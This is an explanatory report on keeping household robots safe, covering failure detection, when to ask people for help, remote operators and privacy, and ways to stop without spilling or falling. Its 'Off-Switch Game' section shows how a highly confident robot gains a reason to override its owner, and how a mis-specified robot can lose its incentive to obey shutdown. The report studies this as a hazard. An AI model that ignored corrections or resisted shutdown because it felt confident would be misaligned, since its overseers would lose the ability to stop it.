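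The researchers measured the share of failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%.

| Test | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 64.6% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| Simulation, new skills | 62.5% | 30.1% | 67.8% | 39.0% |
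| Physical robot | 44.5% | 25.1% | 47.6% | 25.8% |

VLA-TuG is clearly better when the robot needs a skill that the detector has never seen. But on a physical robot doing a new task, which is the case most like a home, both detectors are only slightly better than chance at warning in time.

Most of these detectors also predict whether the task will fail rather than whether anyone will be harmed, so a detector trained on success and failure labels learns to treat a task completed unsafely as acceptable. The tests used objects such as bowls, cups, towels and chairs, and didn't measure whether a detector responds to a child or a pet.

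### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

To use an unfamiliarity score, a robot needs a threshold above which it treats a situation as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction can set this threshold from past cases so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

Suppose engineers record 99 ordinary runs, in which nothing went wrong, and note the highest score in each. They will accept a false alarm in 10% of ordinary runs. They sort the scores and count up to position k:

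k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈(99 + 1)(1 − 0.10)⌉ = 90

Here n is the number of recorded runs, α is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the 90th smallest score.

We can see why this works by adding the next ordinary run's score to the list, which makes 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. It is above the threshold only if it falls in the last ten places, from 91 to 100, so the chance is 10%. Ties can only make this chance smaller.

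The calculation makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produces random numbers would also meet it, raising false alarms in 10% of ordinary runs while missing most hazards.

The number of recorded runs also limits how low the allowed false-alarm rate can be. With 99 runs, the engineers can't promise a rate below 1%, because the threshold would have to be higher than any score they have recorded. To promise a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary runs, they need at least 999 recorded runs.

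FAIL-Detect and several other detectors use a threshold that changes during the run, since a score that is normal while the robot grasps a mug may be alarming while it drives. Lee and Har use a fixed threshold because robots often work at a different speed in unfamiliar conditions, so the tenth second of one run may not correspond to the tenth second of another.

Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms requires recordings of failed runs. VLA-TuG uses successful and failed runs to look for a threshold that meets a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. If it finds none, it reports that the detector can't meet the targets, which an engineer is better off learning before the robot enters a home. It found no such threshold in four to seven of 14 repetitions of the experiment, depending on the targets.

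### Why a new home or pet breaks the guarantee

The argument about the 100 places holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their probabilities. If all 99 recorded runs come from homes without pets and the family buys a puppy, the next run is different from the rest. The puppy might push half of all ordinary runs above the threshold, which would make the false-alarm rate 50%, regardless of the rate the engineers promised.

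Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often limits on false alarms hold. On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG stayed within its limit in every repetition for which it found a threshold. On new tasks, it did so in 40% to 86% of such repetitions, depending on the limit. A standard conformal method stayed within the limit in at most 21% of repetitions on new tasks.

Even without a puppy, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 90 of every 100 runs take place in the kitchen, where 5% trigger a false alarm, and 10 take place in the nursery, where 55% do. That makes 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 false alarms per 100 runs, as promised, but the robot is almost useless in the nursery. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each room if they had enough runs from each. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for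 every possible circumstance is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

Some methods weaken the requirement. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives recent cases more weight, which helps if the home changes gradually. If each run counts for 1% less than the one after it, a run from 100 runs ago has about 37% of the weight of the latest. For sudden and unknown changes, other methods adjust the threshold as results arrive. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that these methods guarantee the error rate only on average over time. A robot could meet such a guarantee over a year and still make many of its errors in the puppy's first week.

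Conformal prediction is useful for setting a starting threshold, and robots can use it to decide when to ask a person a question. But its formal guarantee is weakest in the unfamiliar situations that the detector is meant to catch.

### Twenty false alarms a day

Even a very good detector will mostly raise false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 situations a day, one of which is hazardous and new. Its detector catches 95% of such hazards and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, so it raises about 20 false alarms a day and at most one correct one. These figures are illustrative, and the detector's error rates are much lower than those published for new tasks.

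On an average day the robot raises 0.95 real alarms and 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the share that are real:

P(hazard | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

About 1 alarm in 22 would be real. With the 10% error allowance from the earlier example, the robot would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 1 alarm in 106 would be real.

This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because failures are common in them. If half of all situations were hazardous, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of VLA-TuG's alarms on familiar tasks should be real, depending on the settings. But with their false-alarm limits, this is possible only if failures are frequent.

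For half of its alarms to be real, the robot in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000. A second check that cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones would leave the robot with about one false alarm and one real one per day. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and checks that use the same blurred camera image will often be wrong together.

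The robot's first response to an alarm should therefore disrupt the household as little as possible. Twenty two-second pauses would take up only 40 seconds a day, but 20 phone calls would probably lead the owner to switch off the alarms. False alarms also tend to repeat, since a strange-looking coat on a hook may set off the detector every time the robot passes. The robot could avoid many of these repeats by remembering that somebody has already checked the coat.

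Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards. Even if it detects 95% of hazards, the robot in the example misses one about every 20 days.

### Treating the unknown as an obstacle

A simpler policy is to avoid anything the robot doesn't recognise. If a depth sensor detects something solid 40 centimetres ahead, the robot steers around it, whether it is an oxygen machine or a cello. This is a very good default for a machine that just drives around, because it needs no failure score and a false alarm usually leaves only a patch of floor dirty.

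Avoiding every obstacle the depth sensor detects works less well with things that don't behave like furniture. A long curtain looks like a wall to the sensor, so if one hangs in a doorway, the robot may never clean the next room. The designer could let the robot push through anything it recognises as a curtain, but if it mistook a hanging bedsheet for one, it could push into a child behind the sheet.

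A household robot may mistake a person lying on the floor under a blanket for a rug, because both are low and soft. Even if it detects an obstacle, the few centimetres of clearance that suit a chair leg are too little for someone's face. The person may also have fallen and need help, which a robot that only steers around obstacles won't provide. The robot may not recognise even lower things, such as pet waste, as obstacles.

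A cat walking at 1 metre per second covers half a metre in the half-second that a robot may take to react. The robot therefore has to leave more room around anything that might move, including any object it does not recognise.

If a robot with arms avoided everything unfamiliar, it would have to leave much of its work undone, because tidying means picking things up. Avoidance also doesn't help with the pitcher caught in the lamp's cord.

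A sensible compromise is for the robot to identify obstacles by their shape and use recognition to increase the clearance. It should need much stronger evidence to treat a solid-looking object as something it can push through or pick up. If it mistakes a cushion for a cat, it takes an unnecessary detour, but the opposite mistake could hurt the cat.

### Mistaking the new for the familiar

All these methods work only if something looks or behaves differently when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. The most dangerous cases are those where nothing does, such as when a vision system labels a jigsaw as a rug with high confidence and the planner gets no warning.

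Movement policies make similar mistakes. In one simulated test, Lee and Har moved the plate on which the robot had to put a bowl. The robot picked up the bowl correctly, then put it where the plate used to be. Their detector caught this mistake, but it did much worse on another set of tasks with moved objects. The policy failed in 79% of those runs, and the five detectors compared scored between 0.37 and 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. Some did worse than guessing because they tended to rate failed runs as more normal than successful ones.

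Disagreement between models doesn't help a robot recognise an unfamiliar situation if all the models have learned the same shortcut. This is a particular risk for altered copies of one model, which share its training data and most of its behaviour. Measuring distance from the training data also fails if the score leaves out whatever is new. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score could stay low even with a hamster in front of the gripper.

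A score based on camera images can't show whether the folded cloth still has paint inside. Tsai and colleagues suggest treating such facts as unknown rather than safe, so the robot has to check them before it acts. It does this even when no alarm has gone off, so it can catch errors that a confidence score misses.

Doing this for every action would be slow, so designers would have to reserve it for actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm. It also works only for facts that a person or a model has identified as needing a check.

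## Deciding when to ask the household or a remote operator

A robot that can't tell whether a folded cloth still has paint inside can ask its owner, who may well remember. But answering interrupts people, and a robot that asks about every cloth, cup and cable saves little work. Designers therefore have to decide when a question is worth the interruption and who should receive it.

### What a question costs and saves

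The basic rule is to ask when

p × H > c

A robot should ask before acting when pH > c, where p is the chance that acting without asking goes wrong, H is the harm if it does, and c is the cost of interrupting someone. Suppose a robot dusting a shelf estimates a 2% chance of breaking a €500 heirloom. Its expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = €10. If an interruption costs the owner the equivalent of €1, the robot should ask. If it is doing laundry and has the same 2% chance of ruining a €2 sock, the expected loss is only €0.04, so it should continue without asking.

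The robot should ask when its chance of error exceeds c/H, which is 0.2% for the heirloom and 50% for the sock. It should therefore ask before moving the heirloom even if it is 99% sure it can do so safely, but it need not ask about the sock even if it is only 60% sure.

The rule assumes that the answer removes the risk. If the owner's advice to hold the heirloom by its base only lowers the chance of breaking it from 2% to 0.5%, asking saves an expected 0.015 × €500 = €7.50, which is still more than the €1 it costs to ask. If nobody in the house knows how to hold it either, asking them saves nothing.

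The robot's estimate of p is the least reliable part of this calculation. If it puts the chance of breaking the heirloom at 0.1% when the true figure is 2%, it calculates an expected loss of €0.50 and doesn't ask. An overconfident robot therefore asks too few questions, just as it raises too few alarms.

Safety requirements stay outside this calculation. A robot can ask for facts that bear on them, such as whether the baby is in bed, but it shouldn't treat the answer as permission to break them.

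The cost of interrupting rises during the day, partly because people who get 20 questions start to answer "yes" without looking. Asking several questions at once can reduce this cost. Suppose a robot finds ten loose papers, each with a 5% chance of being worth €10 to somebody. The expected loss from throwing one away is €0.50, so asking about a single paper isn't worth a €1 interruption. But if the robot puts all ten in a tray and asks about them together, it avoids an expected loss of €5 for perhaps €2 of the owner's time.

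### KnowNo and its successors

KnowNo, the best-known system for deciding when a robot should ask, is built around a language model (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023, *Robots That Ask For Help*). In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

In KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software reads off the probability it gives each letter. KnowNo discards every option below a cutoff, which it sets by conformal prediction on up to 400 labelled examples. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several. For instance, if the cutoff were 0.3 and the model gave the plastic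 bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot would ask which bowl to use.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen, and on a fixed arm that sorted toy food to match a person's tastes. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options to the list, most likely first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
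|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |

In each test, KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often than the simpler method for the same share of correct plans. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting runs. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in a real home would probably ask less often, but few families would put up with a rate close to 92%.

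In the kitchen tests, KnowNo met the researchers' 85% target for plans, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because the arm can fail to move a bowl even when the robot has chosen the right one. Its statistical guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that the person answers accurately. New tasks also have to resemble the labelled examples, which took about four hours to prepare for the sorting test.

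A bigger problem for home use is that KnowNo counts every mistake equally. Putting an apple in the wrong bin uses up as much of the 15% error allowance as putting metal in the microwave. Under the p × H rule, the robot should ask much more readily about the microwave. A designer could calibrate a stricter cutoff for dangerous tasks, but would first have to know which tasks are dangerous.

The language models in these tests are long out of date. When Ren and colleagues tried the weaker GPT-3.5 without a physical robot, KnowNo kept the same share of correct plans by asking for help in 86% of cases. Newer models should therefore need to ask less, although the paper can't show how much less.

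By late 2026, some designs let the general-purpose model that plans the task also decide when to ask for help. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a planner that checks the result of each step before choosing whether to act, look again, ask for clarification, retry, replan or stop. If a grasp fails because the cup's handle was hiding the right place to hold it, the robot looks from another side instead of asking the owner. If someone corrects the robot without being asked, for example by calling out "not the red cup, the blue one", a separate monitor interrupts the planner.

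This is more flexible than a multiple-choice question, because the robot can often find the answer itself. But it is a design proposal, and a planner that decides for itself when to ask has no guaranteed error rate. Developers could add a guarantee by applying KnowNo's calibration to a newer model. The method doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but it does require access to them, which not every commercial model provides.

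### Planning to be near a helper

KnowNo assumes that a helper is available, but the CoBots, wheeled robots that Manuela Veloso's group built at Carnegie Mellon University, had to find one. They escorted visitors and carried things around office buildings, but they had no arms and so couldn't press lift buttons. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) made asking people nearby for help a normal part of the robot's work. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Humans* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) describes a robot that chooses its route based partly on where it is likely to find someone willing to help.

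Suppose one lift is 60 seconds away, with a 20% chance that someone is there, and another is 120 seconds away, with a 90% chance. If nobody is there, the robot waits five minutes on average. The nearer lift therefore takes an average of 60 + 0.8 × 300 = 300 seconds and the farther one takes 120 + 0.1 × 300 = 150 seconds, so the robot should go to the farther one.

A household robot could plan its day in the same way. It might dust the shelf that holds the heirloom while the owner is making lunch in the next room, and leave the hall floor for when the house is empty. However, the two or three people in a home would get all of the robot's requests, which in an office building are shared among dozens.

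### Why an uncertain robot should accept "no"

Asking is pointless if the robot ignores an unwelcome answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this problem using a model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

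Suppose a robot is about to throw out some papers on the table. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth +10, and a 40% chance that they are notes for tomorrow, in which case it is worth −10. If the robot acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide and the owner always chooses correctly, it gets +10 when the papers are unwanted and 0 when they are notes, so it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4 is the 40% chance of a mistake times its harm of 10. This is the asking rule for a case where asking has no downside.

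The result changes if the owner sometimes makes the wrong choice, by keeping rubbish or letting the notes go.

| Robot's choice | 60% sure the owner wants the papers gone | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide, who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| Let the owner decide, who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |

The less certain robot still does better by letting a fallible owner decide. The more certain robot has an expected value of 9 if it acts and 8.5 if it defers, so it has a reason to ignore the owner. If it were completely certain, it would gain nothing by deferring, even to an owner who never made mistakes.

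That might be acceptable if the robot were right 95% of the time when it was 95% confident, but it may be just as confident when it has mistaken the notes for junk mail. Carey (2017) makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that a robot with a wrong model of what people want can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Uncertainty is a good reason for a robot to ask, but a stop button has to work however confident the robot is, so the safety layer should obey the button without consulting the planner.

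### How 1X supervises NEO

A remote operator can help with a job that nobody at home has the time or skill to guide. 1X offers bookable operator sessions with NEO. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month for robots that ship later. The monthly plan requires a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

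The operator controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset, and each session also provides training data. Even with an operator, the household still has to do some jobs itself. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, as Road to VR reports in *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

1X doesn't appear to have published what share of NEO's work needs an operator. Early demonstrations suggest the share was large. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article, describes a day that the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern spent with the robot. An operator controlled NEO throughout as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Børnich has acknowledged that operators will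 do a considerable part of the work at first. Stern's test took place around the launch in October 2025, so NEO may do more by itself now.

It is also unclear whether any customer has a NEO yet. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, reported that customers had reserved 10,000 robots, a year's planned production, within five days of the launch. The first robots were going to employees to test at home, and 1X promised that some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". As of early December, 1X does not seem to have announced how many robots it has delivered to customers.

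If all 10,000 robots reach homes, 1X could run short of operators. One hour of help per robot per day would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. If each robot instead called for help only with the 20 daily false alarms in the earlier example, and each call took two minutes, 1X would need about 830 people. In practice it would need more, because many families would want help at the same times of day.

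A booked session suits a chore that the owner already knows will be difficult, such as folding a fitted sheet. If the robot unexpectedly finds a lamp cord caught around a pitcher, a remote operator can help right away only if 1X keeps operators on call and the owner has agreed in advance to give them access.

### Slow operators and lost connections

A remote operator sees the room slightly late, and the robot receives each command later still. Suppose the video takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.25 seconds to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to travel back. In that half-second, a robot hand moving at 60 centimetres per second travels 30 centimetres. If a poor connection means the video takes one second to arrive, the hand travels about 80 centimetres before it can respond.

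Operators are therefore suited to decisions that can wait, such as how to free the cord, but the robot has to stop its own arm when a child runs up. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a fast monitor that can slow or stop the body under fixed safety rules without waiting for the planner. The same arrangement would work with a human operator.

According to 1X, every NEO has an onboard computer that can run safety-critical functions without relying heavily on remote servers. This should allow NEO to stay safe during an outage. But 1X doesn't seem to have explained what the robot does if the connection drops while a remote operator is using it to lift a stack of plates. EU law will require that a lost connection not create a hazard, so someone must decide in advance what the robot will do with the plates.

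When an operator reconnects after their picture froze for ten seconds, they may not know that the dog has moved, and commands sent during the outage may arrive late. The robot should discard old commands and send a fresh view before it accepts new ones. Grid Robotics makes a similar point about changes of plan. After a request to cancel, the system must confirm that the previous movement has ended and that the robot is in a suitable holding position before it starts another.

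Household members can be slow to reply too. An owner in a meeting may not see a message for 40 minutes. Where possible, the robot should ask before it picks anything up, so that it isn't holding a full mug while it waits. It also shouldn't treat silence as permission.

### Who sees inside the home

Help from a remote operator also reduces the household's privacy. Buyers of the first NEOs must agree that 1X employees may see them and their homes through the robot's cameras, as both Компьютерра and Ynetnews' *NEO* report. 1X promises that an operator will connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and that a light on NEO's head will show when one is connected. It also promises that the software can blur people and that owners can close rooms to the robot. The owner can end a task at any time, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

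Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, where owners who share more data get a more useful robot. This fairly describes the trade-off for someone who lives alone, but in a shared home one person can decide how much of everyone's data is shared.

These controls also mainly cover live sessions, while recordings can spread much further. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?* (2022), Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review traced intimate pictures that test versions of iRobot's vacuum had taken in 2020. One showed a woman on a toilet and another a child lying on a floor. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label training data, and workers in Venezuela shared them in online groups. iRobot replied that these were development robots, not products on sale, and that the testers had signed agreements to send in video.

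The testers had agreed to be recorded, but probably few of them imagined gig workers on another continent discussing the recordings. A light on NEO's head wouldn't have prevented this, because it shows only when an operator is connected, not who looks at the recording later. Consent to remote help should therefore cover who may see the images afterwards, for what purpose and for how long. An interviewee in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* warns that stored footage can also attract hackers or a search warrant, so deleting the images promptly would protect people better than any promise about access.

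Guests are in a weaker position than owners because they haven't signed anything and may not know what the light means. Blurring their faces helps, but the operator still has to see where they are to avoid hitting them, and blurring could hide that someone is in pain. A reasonable policy would be for the robot to announce each session aloud before it starts and let anyone in the room end it. If a visitor objects, the robot can leave a chore like putting on a fitted sheet until later.

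The asking rule can account for privacy by penalizing questions to an operator more than questions to the owner. The robot can also reduce that penalty by sending less data. To find out whether a bowl is safe in the microwave, it could send a cropped photograph of the bowl instead of live video of the kitchen.

### When nobody suitable is at home

The people in a home and the operator know different things. An operator may know how to free a tangled cord but can't know whether the family has finished with the jigsaw, which a six-year-old in the home might know.

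The policy of letting anyone add a restriction but only a few people lift one also works for a child's answers. If the child says "don't touch that, it's Grandma's", the robot can leave the object alone until an adult is available, but if the child says "Mum lets me have the scissors", it should check with Mum. As the off-switch table shows, a yes from someone who is often wrong adds little, while obeying a mistaken no usually leaves only some untidiness.

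A person with dementia who can't remember whether they have taken their tablets may still be able to say whether they want the curtains open. The robot should ask about present wishes in simple terms and respect the answers, because it is the person's home. It shouldn't rely on their memory for anything dangerous, such as whether a pan on the hob is empty. It could check the pan with a sensor or contact a relative or carer whom the person chose earlier, ideally while the person could still discuss what that contact may see and decide.

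A dog can't answer questions, but the robot can use its behaviour as evidence. If the dog growls or backs into a corner when the robot approaches, the robot should give it more room. The robot shouldn't treat a sleeping dog's lack of reaction as permission to drive past its paws.

When only the dog is at home, the robot can message the owner, call an operator if the owner has allowed it, or postpone the job. Postponing is often the best choice. In the papers example, waiting until a reliable owner comes home is worth 6 minus the penalty for a few hours' clutter, compared with 2 for throwing them out now. But a robot can't postpone a decision about a mug it is already carrying.

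## Stopping, setting down the load and other fallbacks

If a robot carrying hot tea stops suddenly because it detects a child in its path, the tea can fly out of the mug. If the robot loses power, it may drop the mug or fall over. Designers therefore have to decide how the robot should stop, how early it must begin slowing down, and what it should do with its load afterwards.

### Three ways to stop a machine

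IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. The machine coasts or its brakes clamp, and no software controls how it comes to rest.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on afterwards.

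A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, suits a circular saw better than a robot carrying a full mug. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, the robot drops the mug. A spring that holds the gripper shut would prevent this, but it could also trap a child's finger. A Category 2 stop is the gentlest because it leaves the power on, so the arm can keep holding the mug level, but it relies on motors and software that may be faulty.

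A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button. It has to be category 0 or 1, since the person may be pressing the button because the controls have failed. The robot's safety functions trigger a protective stop automatically, for example when a scanner detects somebody too close, and the robot can resume once the danger has passed. A protective stop may use any of the three categories, but in category 2 a safety function has to check that the robot stays still.

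### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while it reacts and then while it brakes:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking rate. Suppose the robot drives at 0.8 m/s, a slow walking pace, and reacts in 0.3 seconds. It can brake at 1 m/s² when carrying an empty cup, but only at 0.4 m/s² when the cup is full.

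- Empty cup: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8²/(2 × 1) = 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56 metres
- Full cup: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8²/(2 × 0.4) = 0.24 + 0.80 = 1.04 metres

The full cup adds almost half a metre to the braking distance. The robot can avoid this by driving more slowly, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. At 0.56 metres per second, it can stop gently within 0.56 metres, the same distance as the hard stop from full speed.

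The reaction time must count every delay between the hazard appearing and the brakes acting. Tsai and colleagues point out that these delays include perception, computation, the controller's update delay and any movements the robot has already committed to. If the robot must first finish a half-second batch of movements, both distances grow by 0.4 metres.

### Stopping without a spill

While a robot brakes at a steady rate a, the surface of the liquid settles at an angle θ given by tan θ = a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle is about 6 degrees at 1 m/s² and 2 degrees at 0.4 m/s². If the braking starts abruptly, the liquid swings well past that angle before it settles.

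Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, plan a stop by treating the liquid as a pendulum whose length depends on the container's width and the liquid's depth. Twenty times a second, their software works out the fastest stop over the next two seconds that keeps the liquid's surface within a chosen tilt. It does this during normal movement too, so a plan is ready when an emergency comes.

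The test used a fixed robot arm carrying water in a cylinder 8 centimetres wide, with a tilt limit of 5 degrees. The arm was moving at about half a metre per second when the stop began.

| How the arm planned its stop | Time to stop | Greatest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the liquid | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct model | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Pendulum 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |
| Pendulum 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |

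Without the model, the water rose 16.4 millimetres up the side of the container and spilled. With the correct model, it rose less than 4 millimetres, and the stop took only 0.14 seconds longer. Both versions had the same penalty for jerky movement, so that penalty alone was not enough to prevent the spill.

This is good evidence that a robot can stop quickly without spilling, but doing so in a home would be harder. The method needs the liquid to be level when the stop begins, so the robot must always carry drinks smoothly. The pendulum model fits cylinders and boxes better than the more complicated shapes of many real mugs. The method also treats every direction as equally safe, so the arm might avoid a spill by swinging the mug towards a child.

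### When braking cannot prevent contact

The hard stop from 0.8 metres per second takes 1.1 seconds, with 0.3 seconds to react and 0.8 seconds to brake. In that time, a cat running at 3 metres per second covers 3.3 metres. If it runs straight at the robot, the robot has to detect it about 3.9 metres away to be stationary when they meet. A cat that runs out from under the sofa will be much closer than that when the robot first detects it, and a cat can still run into a robot that has stopped.

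The robot's body therefore has to make some collisions harmless. A simple model treats the contact as a spring, which gives a peak force of about:

F = v·√(m·k)

Here v is the speed at which the two bodies meet, m is their effective combined mass and k is the stiffness of the contact. With v = 0.8 m/s, m = 5 kg and k = 10,000 N/m, the force is about 180 newtons. A soft cover that reduces the stiffness to a quarter halves the force to about 90 newtons. Quartering the effective mass would do the same. A cover, like a lid on the mug, works even when the robot fails to detect anyone.

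Industrial robots that share a space with workers are subject to published limits on contact. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218 includes the requirements for these robots from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. That specification set separate limits for each part of the body. It allowed a robot pressing on or trapping a person to apply up to 140 newtons to the chest and 65 to the face, roughly the weights of 14 and 7 kilograms. It doubled the limits for brief bumps to most of the body, but not to the head.

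The pressure limits that accompany these forces come from tests on 100 healthy adults, in which researchers recorded when pressure began to hurt. The limits don't cover toddlers, frail 85-year-olds or cats. A maker of home robots can use them as a starting point but would need lower limits for many people in a home, and there is no agreement on how much lower they should be.

The limits also assume a robot arm on a stable base. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, describes the right limits for humanoids as completely unknown. Random contact with bystanders is the main concern at home, but the report adds that the existing limits are for deliberate work alongside a robot and generally don't cover it.

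### Why a humanoid falls when it loses power

A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base usually stays upright when it loses power. A humanoid on two legs stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, its knees and ankles give way. If it locks its joints in mid-step, it may still topple. Prather and Keller observe that braking every joint and switching off is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but that engineers must assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable.

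A humanoid's fall can be far more dangerous than the movement it interrupts. The current humanoids in the study group's survey average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. At 0.8 metres per second, a robot of that weight has about 21 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 520 joules, roughly 25 times as much. Almost all the models have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, with 1X's among the few exceptions. Falls and kicks have already hurt people, and Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

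Prather and Keller found that existing safety standards fit humanoid robots badly. The standards typically forbid a stop from creating new hazards, but a humanoid may have to take a step or throw out an arm to stay upright, and could step on a dog's paw. Standards also grade safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour. That works for a switch that wears out, but a humanoid can fall with every part working, because somebody pushed it or the rug slipped. There is no standard test yet for how well a robot's balance works as a safety function. They conclude that makers can reduce the risk of falling but can't eliminate the hazard.

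One proposed scale describes what a robot does when someone presses the emergency stop, a part fails or the power goes out. At level 0, the robot loses power. At level 1, its brakes engage. At level 2, it curls up to take less space and cover its dangerous surfaces, regardless of what is around it. At level 3, it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state, and in one variant its joints keep enough power in reserve to do so after the main supply fails. At level 4, it always moves so that a collapse would miss people and other protected objects.

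Level 4 is what a family would want, but it is hard to achieve in a living room. With a toddler on one side and a dog on the other, the robot may have no safe direction to fall. The study group also gives the example of a safety zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. If a person enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and stays practically still. For a robot of average height, the zone would cover more than 8 square metres, so in many homes the robot would hardly ever walk.

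A stable wheeled base prevents most falls by design, although the robot can still tip if it holds a heavy load too far out. Wheels seem the better choice for a home without stairs. Legs let a robot climb stairs, but they expose the household to the risk of a fall in every room.

### The humanoid standard that leaves out the home

ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an earlier stage than the final draft of the new ISO 13482. It covers only industrial settings, which it defines as workplaces where the public is "excluded or restricted from access", so household robots are outside its scope. A note refers their makers to other standards such as ISO 13482.

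ISO 13482 requires makers to minimise the risk that a robot overturns or falls. But according to Prather and Keller, the tests it refers to are for wheelchairs, and the standard doesn't address robots that balance themselves. A company that sells a two-legged robot for the home therefore has to work out its own way to show that the robot is stable enough.

Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reported that Prather expected the standards work to take another 18 to 36 months. Counting from September 2025, it would finish between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies would not be able to deploy humanoids safely around people until then. 1X promised some customers a NEO in 2026, so homes may receive humanoids before there is a standard for how they balance.

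### Safety filters and backup controllers

A fallback is useful only if it starts in time. A detector for unfamiliar situations may trigger it, but a robot can also be in danger when everything looks familiar, so engineers add checks that compare the robot's movement with its ability to stop.

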